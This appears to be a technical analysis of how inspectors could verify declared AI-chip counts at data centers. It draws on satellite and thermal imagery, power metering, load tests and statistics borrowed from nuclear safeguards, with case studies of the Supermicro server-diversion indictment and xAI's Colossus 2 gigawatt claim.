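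The flight was also hard to arrange. In *Inside the reporting*, Gillies interviews the reporter, Evan Simon, who needed a drone licence and a legal place to take off. A winter storm delayed him by nearly a week. Airspace limits at a nearby park kept the drone below the treeline, so he flew from the garden of a resident opposite the plant. Three experts looked at the images before Floodlight published a minimum number, "at least 15". An inspector in a country that closes its airspace to drones would have to rely on satellites.

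A count of running turbines gives a rough power figure if their capacity is known. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, put the capacity of the 27 turbines at 495 MW, an average of about 18 MW each. Fifteen average turbines could supply up to 275 MW, against an expected peak of 287 MW for the first cluster of 110,000 chips. The two figures are close, but the turbines differ in size and their output that day is unknown. The 275 MW is also a capacity figure based on a legal document, and only the count of 15 turbines comes from the thermal image.

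### Fans, vapour and parked cars at Horinger

Nobody outside China can fly a drone over Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, so Epoch AI uses ordinary high-resolution satellite images to judge which buildings are operating, mainly by looking for moving fans. Many satellites record the different colours of an image a fraction of a second apart, so a turning blade appears in a different position in each colour and leaves coloured fringes, which Epoch AI calls motion artifacts.

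The method gives a fairly detailed history:

- **June 2025:** Building 1 was complete and some of its cooling tower fans showed fringes, so Epoch AI counted it as operational.
- **March 2026:** Vapour hung over some of Building 1's towers. Building 4 had towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI did not count it as fully operational.
- **May 2026:** Building 4 had moving fans and cars parked in front.
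- **August 2026:** Building 5 had moving fans.

Moving fans are the strongest of these signs, because an operator has little reason to run a cooling tower without heat to remove, except to test it or to mislead someone. Vapour confirms that a wet tower is working, but its absence proves little, since a plume is visible only when the air is cool or humid enough for the water to condense. Cars show that people are at work, but those people could as easily be electricians as operators. Epoch AI sensibly also required the building to be finished.

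Motion artifacts also appeared on only some of the fans in each case. That fits a building at part load, one with spare towers, or a full one on a cool day. Epoch AI's estimate that IT power rose from 42 MW to 87 MW in May and 170 MW in August depends on its cooling model, company statements and the assumed rack occupancy of 76%, not on these signs. Building 5 accounts for 83 MW of the August total. It would draw about 55 MW with half of its racks in use and about 109 MW with all of them, and the same fans could be turning in both cases.

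### The study of heat islands around data centers

The most ambitious attempt to see data center heat from orbit is that of Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*. They started from a list of more than 11,000 data centers and kept the 8,472 outside dense urban areas. For each one they took land surface temperatures from 2004 to 2024 out of a MODIS dataset with 500-metre pixels, averaged them by month and removed the seasonal pattern. Then they subtracted the average of the preceding months from the temperature in a given month:

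temperature rise in month i = T_i − (T_(i−1) + T_(i−2) + … + T_(i−k)) ÷ k

With k set to 60 months, the average rise when a data center opened was 2.07 °C, with a range of 0.3 to 9.1 °C. For values of k from one year to ten, the average stayed between 2.03 and 2.12 °C. The rise was still about 1 °C 4.5 kilometres away and was detectable out to 10 kilometres. Marinoni and colleagues attribute it to the data centers' operation and estimate that up to 343 million people live in the areas it reaches.

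Waste heat almost certainly doesn't warm the land that much, so an inspector probably can't use free satellite data to estimate a site's power. Masley, who writes about AI's environmental effects, points out that a building and its car park are perhaps 20 °C hotter in the sun than the grass they replaced. One 500-metre pixel covers 250,000 square metres, so 25,000 square metres of new roof and paving would raise its average by 2 °C even with every server switched off.

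Masley also calculated that a 100 MW data center would supply 12.5 watts per square metre if all its heat somehow reached the ground within 1.6 kilometres. Keeping that ground 1.5 °C warmer, as the study's curve implies, would take at least 15. He guesses that 2–5% of the heat might really reach the ground there, enough to warm it by 0.02–0.05 °C. The upper limit of 12.5 watts per square metre doesn't depend on that guess.

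Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, an analysis for Uptime Institute, also notes that the study's "AI hyperscalers" were mostly 10–20 MW facilities that predate the AI boom, far smaller than 100 MW. By Masley's arithmetic, a 20 MW site could warm that circle by no more than 0.25 °C. Judge agrees that concrete roofs and car parks are enough to explain the result.

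Neither account explains why the temperature jumps in the month of opening and then stays level. Construction should warm the pixel gradually as the roof and paving go in, and waste heat should grow over months or years as the operator fills the halls with servers. Masley says he can't explain the jump and suspects that the opening dates in the database are unreliable. Comparing the data centers with warehouses that opened in the same years would distinguish the two explanations better than either side's calculations. So would plotting the temperature rise against each site's power, which Marinoni and colleagues did not do.

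Between June and October 2025, the researchers measured the effect of waste heat on the air in Phoenix by driving cars with temperature sensors upwind and downwind of the four sites at the same time. The downwind air averaged 1.3 to 1.6 °F (0.7 to 0.9 °C) warmer and was up to 4 °F warmer. The warming was detectable for about a third of a mile.

In principle, such readings could be used to calculate the site's heat output in megawatts, which equals the mass of air crossing the site each second times its specific heat and its warming. But calculating that mass requires the height of the plume. If air warms by 0.8 °C in a wind of 3 metres a second across a site 500 metres wide, sensors at car height can't distinguish a plume 30 metres deep, which carries about 42 MW, from one 100 metres deep, which carries about 139 MW.

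### Power estimates for reactors

Nuclear analysts have worked on the same problem for longer, and they too have mostly been able to tell only whether a plant is running. At Portsmouth, Bernstein compared an image from February 1991 with one from March 1994, after the plant had shut down 85–90% of the enrichment stages in one of its three process buildings. That building had become cooler relative to the other two. He thought satellites could very likely show whether such a plant was running, and perhaps whether one building had stopped, but that smaller changes inside a building would be undetectable at virtually any resolution. Because of flaws in his two images, he could not be definite even about the single building.

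38 North's *Checks and Balances* (2016) examined thermal images of North Korea's Yongbyon site from January 2015 to August 2016. Heat at the Radiochemical Laboratory in spring 2016 supported other evidence that North Korea was reprocessing spent fuel. The 5-megawatt reactor showed no significant change, so it was either off or running at very low power, and the images could not show which.

Even if all 110,000 chips in the worked example were idle, the IT equipment would still draw about 66 MW, so a completely cold cooling yard would be hard to reconcile with the declared chip count.

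Estimating a reactor's actual power has usually required more than surface temperature. *Cooling tower and plume modeling for satellite remote sensing applications* (Powers, 1995) proposes calculating it from the heat that the cooling towers dissipate, which requires a model of the tower and its plume. Power is easier to estimate at plants that discharge into a lake, because the warm water spreads over a surface that a sensor can see. A model of how the water mixes can then give the plant's output until ice covers the lake. Data centers rarely discharge their heat into lakes.

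According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Tamara Patton derived an upper bound on the thermal capacity of Pakistan's Khushab reactors from the area of their cooling towers, which she measured in three-dimensional reconstructions of satellite images. She did not use temperature. Counting chillers gives the same kind of upper bound for a data center.

Vapor plumes are another sign of operation. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using commercial imaging satellites to detect the operation of plutonium-production reactors*, used declassified spy photographs to show that satellites with one-meter pixels could detect plumes from large cooling towers. *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* uses machine learning to estimate emissions from the plumes. Such a model must be trained on many plants with recorded output. Hardly any data centers publish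 their hourly load, so nobody could yet train one for them.

### From running units to chips

Suppose a thermal image of the first cluster at Colossus 2 showed only 60 of its 121 chillers warm. At about 1.65 MW each, those 60 could remove at most about 99 MW of heat, well below the 239 MW that the declared chips need at full load.

That would show that the site was running and was far from its peak. It would not show how many chips the site has, because about 46,000 chips at full load produce 99 MW, and so do 110,000 chips of which about a fifth are busy. The number of warm chillers isn't a reliable guide to the load either. Chillers often run more efficiently at part load, so an operator may spread a small amount of heat over all 121, and every unit would look warm in the image.

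## How large a false declaration the check can expose

Even an honest declaration almost never matches a site's observed power exactly, so an inspector has to decide how large a gap to tolerate. With a given set of measurements, tolerating a larger gap reduces false alarms about honest operators but lets more false declarations pass.

### The decision rule

The comparison comes down to one ratio:

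R = observed power ÷ expected power

The expected power follows from the declared chip count. The measured and expected power must describe the same condition, such as the site's peak. If R, the ratio of measured to expected power, is 1.2 and the operator declared 100,000 chips, the apparent count is 120,000.

The expected power is a product of uncertain factors, including server power per chip, IT overhead and PUE, so their errors multiply. Taking the natural logarithm of R turns the product into a sum, which is easier to work with because the sum of several independent errors roughly follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. For an honest site, the curve centres on ln R = 0, and its standard deviation, σ, measures the total error. A σ of 0.08 means a typical error of about 8%. If an operator declares 100,000 chips and has 130,000, the curve keeps its width but centres on ln 1.3.

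A normally distributed value has a 5% chance of falling more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean, and the same chance of falling that far below it. An inspector who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each direction therefore flags a site when ln R is more than 1.645σ from zero.

Catching a violation reliably takes a larger gap. If the true count puts the centre of the curve exactly on the threshold, half of all readings fall short of it and the inspector misses the violation. To catch it 95% of the time, the centre has to lie another 1.645σ beyond the threshold, or 3.29σ from zero. The inspector therefore reliably catches a false declaration only if the true count is at least e^(3.29σ) times the declared count, or at most the declared count divided by that factor.

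The 5% and 95% are conventions borrowed from nuclear safeguards, the inspections that guard against the diversion of civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) reports that an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommended a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion and a false-alarm rate below 5%. The group submitted these numbers in 1977 as provisional guidelines, not requirements, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The values have no particular justification for data centers, but using them allows a direct comparison with the nuclear case.

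### A site declaring 100,000 chips

With satellite images alone, the best available error figure is from Epoch AI, whose estimates of IT power from cooling equipment fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Since 80% of a normal distribution lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean, σ is ln 1.4 ÷ 1.28, or about 0.26. The threshold is a factor of 1.54, so the inspector flags a site that declares 100,000 chips only if its apparent count is above 154,000 or below 65,000. The check would catch a false declaration at least 95% of the time only if the site actually had about 237,000 chips or more, or about 42,000 or fewer.

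Smaller violations have a good chance of passing. The inspector would flag the site 46% of the time if it held 150,000 chips and 17% of the time if it held 120,000.

The table repeats the calculation for two better kinds of access, using illustrative error figures. The first is electricity meters on the site, with an assumed error of 8%. The second is a load test, with an assumed error of 2.5%. In this agreed run, the operator switches the declared chips between known states while the inspector meters the site.

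| Method | Error (σ) | Inspector flags an apparent count | Inspector catches, 95% of the time, a true count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside imagery | 26% | above 154,000 or below 65,000 | above 237,000 or below 42,000 |
| Site meters | 8% | above 114,000 or below 88,000 | above 130,000 or below 77,000 |
| Load test | 2.5% | above 104,000 or below 96,000 | above 109,000 or below 92,000 |

With site meters, the check would reliably catch an operator that added at least 30% to its declared chips or removed at least 23%. The two limits differ because the errors multiply.

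The imagery row covers only the error in estimating IT power. Converting that power into a chip count adds a second error. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so a small error adds little to a large one. If the declaration names the GB200 and its server, the conversion error is around 6%, and the upper limit rises from 237,000 to about 242,000. If the declaration gives only 100,000 H100-equivalents, which could draw anywhere from 85 to 210 MW, the inspector would reliably catch only a site with more than about 338,000 H100-equivalents or fewer than 30,000.

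### Choosing the false-alarm rate

An inspector with poor measurements gains little by lowering the threshold. If a 20% risk of a false alarm in each direction were acceptable, the smallest undeclared surplus that imagery reliably exposes would fall from 137,000 chips to 92,000, which is still almost as many as the operator declared.

The IAEA generally makes the opposite choice. According to its safeguards glossary, it sets the false-alarm probability of its accounting tests to a small value, such as 1%, to limit the number of discrepancies that inspectors must investigate. With false-alarm and missed-detection rates of 1% each, an inspector using imagery would flag a site if its estimated count exceeded 184,000 chips, but would reliably catch only sites with more than about 284,000. The glossary also lists common detection probabilities for sampling of 20%, 50% and 90%, all below 95%. At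 90% detection and the original 5% false-alarm rate, the limit for imagery is 216,000 chips.

An inspector who applied the 5% rule in both directions to the 96 data centers that Epoch AI follows would get about ten false alarms if every declaration were true. If instead one operator in 100 made a false declaration large enough for the rule to catch 95% of the time, only about 9% of the flagged sites would belong to such an operator, so an alarm justifies a closer look but not an accusation.

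Kuperman and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms interrupt operations, and that operators have responded by ignoring alarms or switching off detection systems. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, argued for accepting more false alarms, since most people were willing to put up with stricter airport screening after the attacks of September 11, 2001. For data centers, the acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what an alarm leads to. If it leads to a request for a week of meter readings, a rule that allows more false alarms does little harm. If it leads to sanctions, or shuts down a site that earns its owner millions of dollars a day, the rule has to allow very few.

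### Testing the assumed errors

The 26% σ for imagery has some support. If errors follow a normal curve with this σ, fewer than 1% of estimates would be off by a factor of two or more. This fits Epoch AI's experience that such errors are possible in theory but have not occurred. Epoch AI's own comparisons would suggest a smaller σ, but it had tuned the model on the same data.

The largest problem is that a normal curve understates how often large errors occur. Epoch AI's first estimate for Fairwater was about four times its current one, an error of more than five standard deviations. A normal curve would produce an error that large about once in 20 million estimates, but this one occurred in a catalogue of fewer than 100 sites. The curve covers only errors in sizing equipment that the analyst has identified correctly, so the analyst has to rule out misidentified equipment separately. Spare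 cooling units also raise an honest site's risk of a false alarm for under-declaration, from 5% to 17% if the site has 20% more cooling than it needs and the factor of 1.4 doesn't already allow for that.

The published ranges for each factor give a rough error budget for the meters. Each standard deviation in the table is the logarithm of the ratio of the range's upper end to its lower end, divided by the square root of 12, which assumes that every value in the range is equally likely.

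| Source of error | Published range | Contribution to σ |
|---|---|---|
| Grid meter and its transformers | up to 0.8% either way | 0.5% |
| IT overhead | 1.14–1.21 | 1.7% |
| Share of rated power drawn in sustained language-model training | 66–76% | 4.1% |
| Rated server power per GB200 chip | 1.67–2.01 kW | 5.3% |
| PUE, if the only meter is at the grid connection | 1.11–1.4 | 6.7% |
| Share of rated power, if the workload is unknown | 36–84% | 24% |

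For a site known to be training language models, combining the first four rows gives an error of about 7% if the inspector has a meter on the computers' own supply. With only a grid meter, the PUE raises the error to about 10%. The assumed 8% lies between these, so it is reasonable when the inspector knows the site's workload. If the site might be serving users at a fraction of its capacity, the last row replaces the third and the error rises to 25%. A precise meter would then be little better than a satellite image at exposing a false declaration.

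Learning the workload, the power cap and the server model would change the result, but a better meter would barely affect it. The third row's share of rated power comes from H100 servers, so applying it to the GB200 is an assumption.

The 2.5% figure for a load test is the least certain of the three. A stress test can bring chips almost exactly to their rated power, but whole servers are less predictable. The H100 servers that Newkirk and colleagues studied stayed at least 14% below their rating, so an inspector who took the expected power from a data sheet would start with an error several times larger than 2.5%. To get near 2.5%, the inspector would have to count the chips in a few of the site's own servers and meter those servers under the same load as the rest.

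### Readings that share the same error

An inspector can read a meter thousands of times, and it is tempting to think that the average must be very accurate. The IAEA distinguishes random error, which varies from one measurement to the next and shrinks when inspectors repeat the measurement, from systematic error, which stays constant and doesn't. Nuclear accountants often write the two together, as Shoman (2024), in *MAPIT User's Guide*, explains for software that simulates their methods:

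measured value = true value × (1 + random error + systematic error)

The random error term changes with every measurement, while the systematic error term stays the same until someone recalibrates the instrument. A wrong value for server power per chip acts as a systematic error, because the inspector divides every reading by the same wrong number.

If n readings each have an independent random error, and all of them share one systematic error, the error of their average is:

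σ = √(random² ÷ n + systematic²)

Suppose a site's load varies randomly by 5% from day to day and the assumed server power is uncertain by 8%. One reading then has a total error of 9.4%, and the smallest surplus the inspector can reliably detect is 36%. Averaging 100 readings reduces the error to 8.0% and the smallest detectable surplus to 30%. Another 10,000 readings would leave it at 30%, because averaging doesn't reduce the uncertainty in server power.

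Treating the readings as independent would be much worse than ignoring them. An inspector who did so would divide the 8% error by the square root of 100, get 0.8%, and flag any gap above 1.3%. That rule would flag 87% of honest sites.

For the GB200, a shared error can be large enough to cause the same false alarm every day. If an inspector expected SpaceX's 1.91 kW per chip at a site that drew Meta's 1.37 kW, 100,000 working chips would look like 72,000, which is below the 88,000 at which the rule for site meters flags a site. A wrong PUE could have the same effect. If the inspector used the default peak value of 1.4 at a site whose true value is 1.2, 100,000 chips would look like 86,000.

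According to the IAEA, inspectors can estimate a systematic error by measuring standards, which are objects whose true value they know. In a data center, a group of racks in which the inspector has counted the chips could serve as the standard. Metering these racks replaces the assumed server power with a measured one. Some bias can remain, for example if the operator's other racks hold a different server or use a lower power cap.

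An inspector can also compare a site's current reading with an earlier one. In Shoman's derivation, a systematic error that affects two successive inventories largely cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If a site drops from 100,000 chips to 95,000, an 8% error in server power shifts the estimated change by 8% of 5,000, or 400 chips. If each reading has a random error of 1%, the inspector would reliably notice a drop of about 4,700 chips, compared with a discrepancy of 23,000 when checking a single reading against the declaration. This method requires the chips to do the same kind of work on both dates, and it doesn't test whether the original declaration was true.

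Dividing a site into halls has a similar advantage when the missing chips are concentrated in one hall. Suppose a site declares ten halls with 10,000 chips each. If 5,000 chips are missing from one hall, that hall's load is half what it should be, which a meter reading with an 8% error would expose. If 500 are missing from every hall, each hall's load is only 5% low, which is within the meter's error.

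Shoman describes the corresponding result for nuclear plants, which Avenhaus and Jaech proved. Splitting an account into smaller areas or shorter periods helps inspectors tell where and when a loss took place. But it does not make them more likely to detect a slow loss spread across those areas or periods, and can make them less likely to. An operator who knows this will spread a diversion evenly.

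### Combining signals

Unlike repeated readings, signals with separate causes of error do make the estimate better. The best combination weights each signal by the inverse of its squared error, and its total error is:

combined σ = 1 ÷ √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …)

Combining two independent estimates, each with an error of 26%, reduces the error to 19%, and combining three reduces it to 15%. At a site declaring 100,000 chips, an inspector with three estimates would reliably catch a true count above 165,000 or below 61,000. With one estimate, those limits widen to 237,000 and 42,000.

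Signals are independent if no single mistake would shift them all. Counting the same chillers in two images taken months apart repeats any mistake about their size. Chillers and turbines are different machines with different specifications, so errors in sizing them are mostly separate. But using the same wrong PUE to convert both counts to facility power would still give them a shared error.

Epoch AI's six estimates for each building at Abilene range from 139 to 190 MW. If they were independent measurements of the same quantity, that spread would imply an error of about 12% for each estimate and 5% for their average. The average is probably less accurate than that, because the direct reports among them could have drawn on the same plan and the rest depend on Epoch AI's own models. All six also describe what the site can support, so they could agree even if an operator had left a quarter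 of the racks empty.

A weak signal adds little precision to a strong one. Combining imagery (26% error) with site meters (8% error) lowers the error to 7.6%, and the smallest surplus the inspector can reliably catch falls only from 30% to 29%. Imagery can still expose a different kind of deception. If an operator brings in power through a cable that bypasses the meters, the meter readings will be precise but too low, and cooling equipment sized for twice the metered load would be a reason to search for the cable. To catch this, the inspector should keep the two estimates separate, since averaging them would hide the disagreement.

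Baker and colleagues propose largely independent layers of verification, so that one layer may catch a violation that another misses. If two independent methods each miss a violation half the time, both miss it a quarter of the time. But if both rely on the operator's statement of server power, one false statement can defeat both.

### A percentage of a growing site

The limits so far are percentages, so the number of chips that can go undetected grows with the size of the site. A load test with an error of 2.5% reliably exposes a surplus of about 9%. That is 9,000 chips at a site declaring 100,000 and 90,000 at a site declaring a million. At Colossus 2, which has about 440,000 chips, it is about 40,000.

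Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably find data centers above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. An operator who put 10,000 undeclared H100s in a separate building would therefore run a real risk of discovery. Whether the same chips would stand out inside a declared site depends on the site's size.

| Method | Surplus reliably caught | Largest declared site at which the inspector reliably catches 10,000 extra chips |
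|---|---|---|
| Outside imagery | 137% | 7,300 chips |
| Site meters | 30% | 33,000 chips |
| Load test | 9% | 117,000 chips |

At a site that declares a million chips, detecting 10,000 undeclared ones would require a total error of no more than 0.3%. The meter at the grid connection alone can be off by more than that.

Better chips make hidden computing power harder to detect, because fewer of them are needed to provide it. For example, 4,000 B200s provide 10,000 H100-equivalents. Hiding that many at a site that declares 100,000 B200s creates a 4% surplus, which a load test at the assumed accuracy would usually miss. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities to fall over time. A limit on hidden chips that is strict enough today may therefore be too loose in a few years.

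### The comparison with nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with this problem for decades at plants that process uranium or plutonium as powders and liquids. They start with the material present at the beginning of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with a new measurement of the stock. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for" and expects it to be nonzero at such plants even if nobody has taken anything, because every measurement has an error.

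The agency then judges the difference in two ways. It checks whether the difference is larger than measurement error would explain, usually by comparing it with two or three standard deviations. It also compares the difference with a fixed amount called the significant quantity, which is roughly enough material to make a nuclear weapon. The significant quantity is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, whatever the size of the plant.

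Lyman gives the formula for the smallest loss that accounting can be expected to detect:

smallest detectable loss = 3.29 × relative error × material processed between inventories

The multiplier of 3.29 is the same as in the rule for chips because both rules assume 95% detection and 5% false alarms. Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant was designed for 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. With an error of 1% and one inventory a year, the smallest detectable loss there is 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities. To detect a loss of one significant quantity, 8 kg, the error would have to be about 0.03%. Kuperman and colleagues found that the IAEA's expected error for such plants was 1% in both 1990 and 2001.

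The IAEA acknowledged that it could not meet its original goal at large plants and adopted a looser one based on what instruments could detect. Kuperman and colleagues object that this lowered the standard to fit the safeguards. The designers of a regime for AI chips would be tempted to do the same. If they defined an acceptable discrepancy as anything within the error of a load test, the largest sites would receive the largest allowances.

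A discrepancy can also raise suspicion without being large enough to prove a violation. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, material stuck inside the equipment had reached about 69 kg by 1994, according to Lyman, and instruments could measure it only to within about 15%, or 10 kg. That uncertainty exceeded one significant quantity, so the IAEA could not rule out a diversion. The operator at first refused to cut the equipment open but agreed after the dispute became public. It spent $100 million on removing and replacing equipment, and announced in November 1996 that the unexplained amount was below 10 kg.

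Suppose a data center declares 100,000 chips, and its site meter readings imply 105,000. That estimate is well below the alarm threshold of 114,000. But with an error of 8%, the true count could be as high as 120,000 at 95% confidence. If the agreement's yardstick were 10,000 undeclared chips, the inspector would have to report that the declaration passed the statistical test, but that 20,000 undeclared chips, twice the yardstick, could still be there.

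No agreement has yet set a significant quantity for AI chips, and it would be harder to define than the one for plutonium. The amount of material in a bomb depends mainly on physics, but the number of chips needed for a dangerous AI system changes with the chip model, the training method and the time available.

Chips are easier to check than plutonium solution because inspectors can count them. Where material comes as separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the IAEA expects no difference between the declared and counted amounts and investigates any that appears. Its inspectors choose a method to suit the size of the shortfall they are looking for. NEI Magazine describes counting to find missing items, instruments with an uncertainty of 1–10% to find items with part of their material gone, and laboratory analysis at 0.1–1% to find the smallest shortfalls. Site meters and a load test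 would have errors in the 1–10% range. To find a gap too small for these methods to detect, an inspector would have to open the racks and count the chips.

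## Detecting chips that are declared but absent

An absent chip draws no power, so a site with fewer chips than its operator declared should draw less than expected. If the load stays low for months, even in the busiest hours, an inspector has reason to suspect that some of the chips are somewhere else. But a site with every chip in place can have a similarly low load if many of the chips are idle, throttled or not yet connected.

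### What idle chips still draw

Idle chips use some power, so a power reading also gives the inspector an upper limit on how many chips are switched on. In the worked example of 110,000 GB200 chips, each chip accounts for about 1.91 kW of server power at full load and about 0.34 kW when idle, if the servers idle at 18% of their rating. The switches and storage draw 29 MW regardless of load. Subtracting the 29 MW from a reading and dividing by 1.91 kW gives the fewest chips that could be drawing the power. Dividing by 0.34 kW instead gives the most that could be switched on.

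| Sustained IT power | Fewest chips | Most chips switched on |
|---|---|---|
| 200 MW | 90,000 | All 110,000 |
| 150 MW | 63,000 | All 110,000 |
| 100 MW | 37,000 | All 110,000 |
| 45 MW | 8,000 | 47,000 |

Any reading between about 66 MW and 239 MW is therefore consistent with an honest declaration. The inspector can conclude that some declared chips are switched off or absent only if the reading is below 66 MW. Even then, the inspector can't tell from the meter whether the chips are off or absent, because a server awaiting repair also draws no power.

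Idle chips also draw too little power to be distinguished from missing ones when the rest of the site is busy. Suppose two operators each declare 110,000 chips and have 66,000 running at full load. The first has the other 44,000 idling in their racks, and its IT equipment draws about 170 MW. The second doesn't have them, and its IT equipment draws about 155 MW. The 15 MW difference is 9% of the load, hardly more than the 8% error assumed for site meters. The inspector also doesn't know how many chips are busy, so a reading of 170 MW could equally come from 74,000 busy chips and no idle ones.

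The best time to compare the two sites is when all work stops, for example between training runs. The same 15 MW is then about 23% of the honest site's load. But the inspector would first have to measure how much power one server of that model draws when idle. The servers in Colorado that Vercellino and colleagues tested idled at 12% of their rating instead of 18%. At 12%, all 110,000 chips would draw about 54 MW, nearly the same as 66,000 chips at 18%.

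Even a year of monitoring may not show a site running at full power. The simulated 10 MW site never exceeded 7.3 MW in a year, so an inspector who expected the full rating would have thought that 27% of the chips were missing. A power cap has a similar effect, because the load repeatedly rises to the same level and stops, as it would if the remaining chips did not exist. But the operator can lift a cap in minutes, so a load test can distinguish throttled or idle chips from absent ones.

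### The Supermicro indictment

The best-documented case of absent chips comes from a criminal prosecution. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment on March 19, 2026, that prosecutors had filed two days earlier. The charges concern servers made by Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), an American company whose co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, is one of three defendants.

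In *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of the servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and that large numbers went on to China without the licence that US law requires. The department gives a figure for the diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when it alleges that at least $510 million worth went to China. The chips were Nvidia H200s and B200s, according to Fortune (2026).

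Thousands of non-working replicas allegedly took the place of the missing servers. The manufacturer's auditors saw some of them in August 2025 at a warehouse the buyer had rented. Prosecutors allege that the defendants later used some of the same replicas to try to pass an inspection by the US Department of Commerce.

One of the three men has since pleaded guilty: Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that, according to a court filing made public on October 9, 2026, he admitted four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to defraud the United States. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro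 Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). The third defendant was a fugitive when the department announced the case, and prosecutors had not accused Supermicro itself of wrongdoing. Sun's plea makes it harder to doubt that a scheme existed, but it proves nothing against Liaw, whom the law presumes innocent.

A power reading would not have exposed the replicas in the warehouse. The buyer was supposedly storing its servers there, and real servers in storage would have drawn no power either.

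A power check could have exposed the replicas if the buyer had declared the servers as installed in a data center. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networks cost $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so $2.5 billion worth of equipment would need about 96 MW at full load. Based on the idle draw in the worked example, it would need about 27 MW even when idle. A hall of replicas would draw almost nothing, which neither a slow month nor a power cap could explain. Even the $510 million worth would need about 20 MW at full load.

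The claim that the servers were in storage would have defeated the power check, but an export rule could limit how long that claim lasts. A licence could require the buyer to name the data center and the date by which the servers will be running. If servers start running one quarter after purchase, as Epoch AI assumes, those bought in 2024 and still in boxes in August 2025 would have been long overdue, while those bought in May 2025 would only just have been due. The power check would then come months after the purchase, too late to stop the first shipments but possibly in time to stop later ones. Until then, an inspector has to test servers in the warehouse, where plugging in a small random sample would be more informative than counting boxes.

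### The gigawatt claim at Colossus 2

On January 17, 2026, Elon Musk announced that xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis was operational and called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". xAI had advertised the site with 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. According to 3DTested, Epoch AI replied on January 19 that the site was running but lacked the cooling to run that many chips at full power, even in winter. Epoch AI estimated from satellite images that the site had about 350 MW of cooling capacity.

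Each GB200 chip in the worked example needs 2.18 kW of IT power, including IT overhead, so 350 MW of cooling could serve at most about 160,000 chips, or 29% of the advertised number. If the cooling also had to remove heat from power supplies and lights, which could multiply the load by up to 1.2, the limit could be as low as 134,000.

The claim fails even under more generous assumptions. Suppose Epoch AI's estimate was too low by its usual error factor of 1.4, so the site could remove 490 MW of heat, and that each chip drew only 1.56 kW of IT power, as in Meta's racks. The site could then have run about 314,000 chips, well short of 550,000. For the site to support a full gigawatt of IT power, the estimate would have had to be too low by a factor of nearly three.

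Musk may have been counting both Memphis sites together, but that wouldn't have been enough either. Epoch AI's estimates of IT power at the time were 340 MW for Colossus 1 and 239 MW for Colossus 2, or 579 MW in total. With a PUE of 1.2, the two sites would have drawn about 695 MW at their peak, including cooling.

The check refuted a claim about power, but it did not settle how many chips were in the building. By the figures above, 550,000 Blackwell chips that were switched on but idle would draw about 330 MW, which the cooling equipment could just have handled. Nobody has suggested that the site held that many idle chips, but an inspector with only the cooling estimate could not have ruled it out. In a formal dispute, the number of chips installed and the number running would therefore have to be separate claims.

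SpaceX, which had acquired xAI in February 2026, later gave investors a more modest account in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated June 1. The filing lists the two clusters of 110,000 chips (210 and 220 MW) at Colossus 2 as online and the next phase as still to come. It gives the combined compute power of Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 as about 1.0 GW, the same figure Musk had used for Colossus 2 alone more than four months earlier. In the same filing, SpaceX still credits xAI with the first "gigawatt-scale" training cluster, so it may define a cluster more broadly than a single site.

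Epoch AI links the second cluster to an image from April 6, so probably only the first 110,000 chips were running in January. The upper limit of 160,000 was valid but about 45% above the likely number, which is normal for a site that is still growing. An operator that had falsely declared 150,000 chips that month would have passed the check.

By June 15, Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 had risen to 946 MW of IT power and about 440,000 chips. The power estimate was unchanged in November. Cooling brings the total to over a gigawatt, so Musk's January claim came true about five months late if he meant the power of the whole facility. The site still had a fifth fewer chips than advertised. Musk had also promised in January that it would reach 1.5 GW by April, but Epoch AI expects it to reach that level in February 2027.

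### How independent the test was

Colossus 2 is the closest thing to a public test of the method on a disputed claim, so it matters whether the outside estimates came from the images or from the company. The source varies by date.

| Date | Estimate | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| August 22, 2025 | About 200 MW of cooling, enough for roughly 110,000 chips | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues' count of 119 chillers |
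| October 19, 2025 | 239 MW of IT power | Figures in SpaceX's 2026 filing |
| January 19, 2026 | About 350 MW of cooling | Epoch AI's reading of satellite images |
| April 6, 2026 | 490 MW of IT power | The filing, which Epoch AI found consistent with the cooling equipment |
| June 15, 2026 | 946 MW of IT power | The expansion planned in the filing, with cooling and turbine estimates in support |

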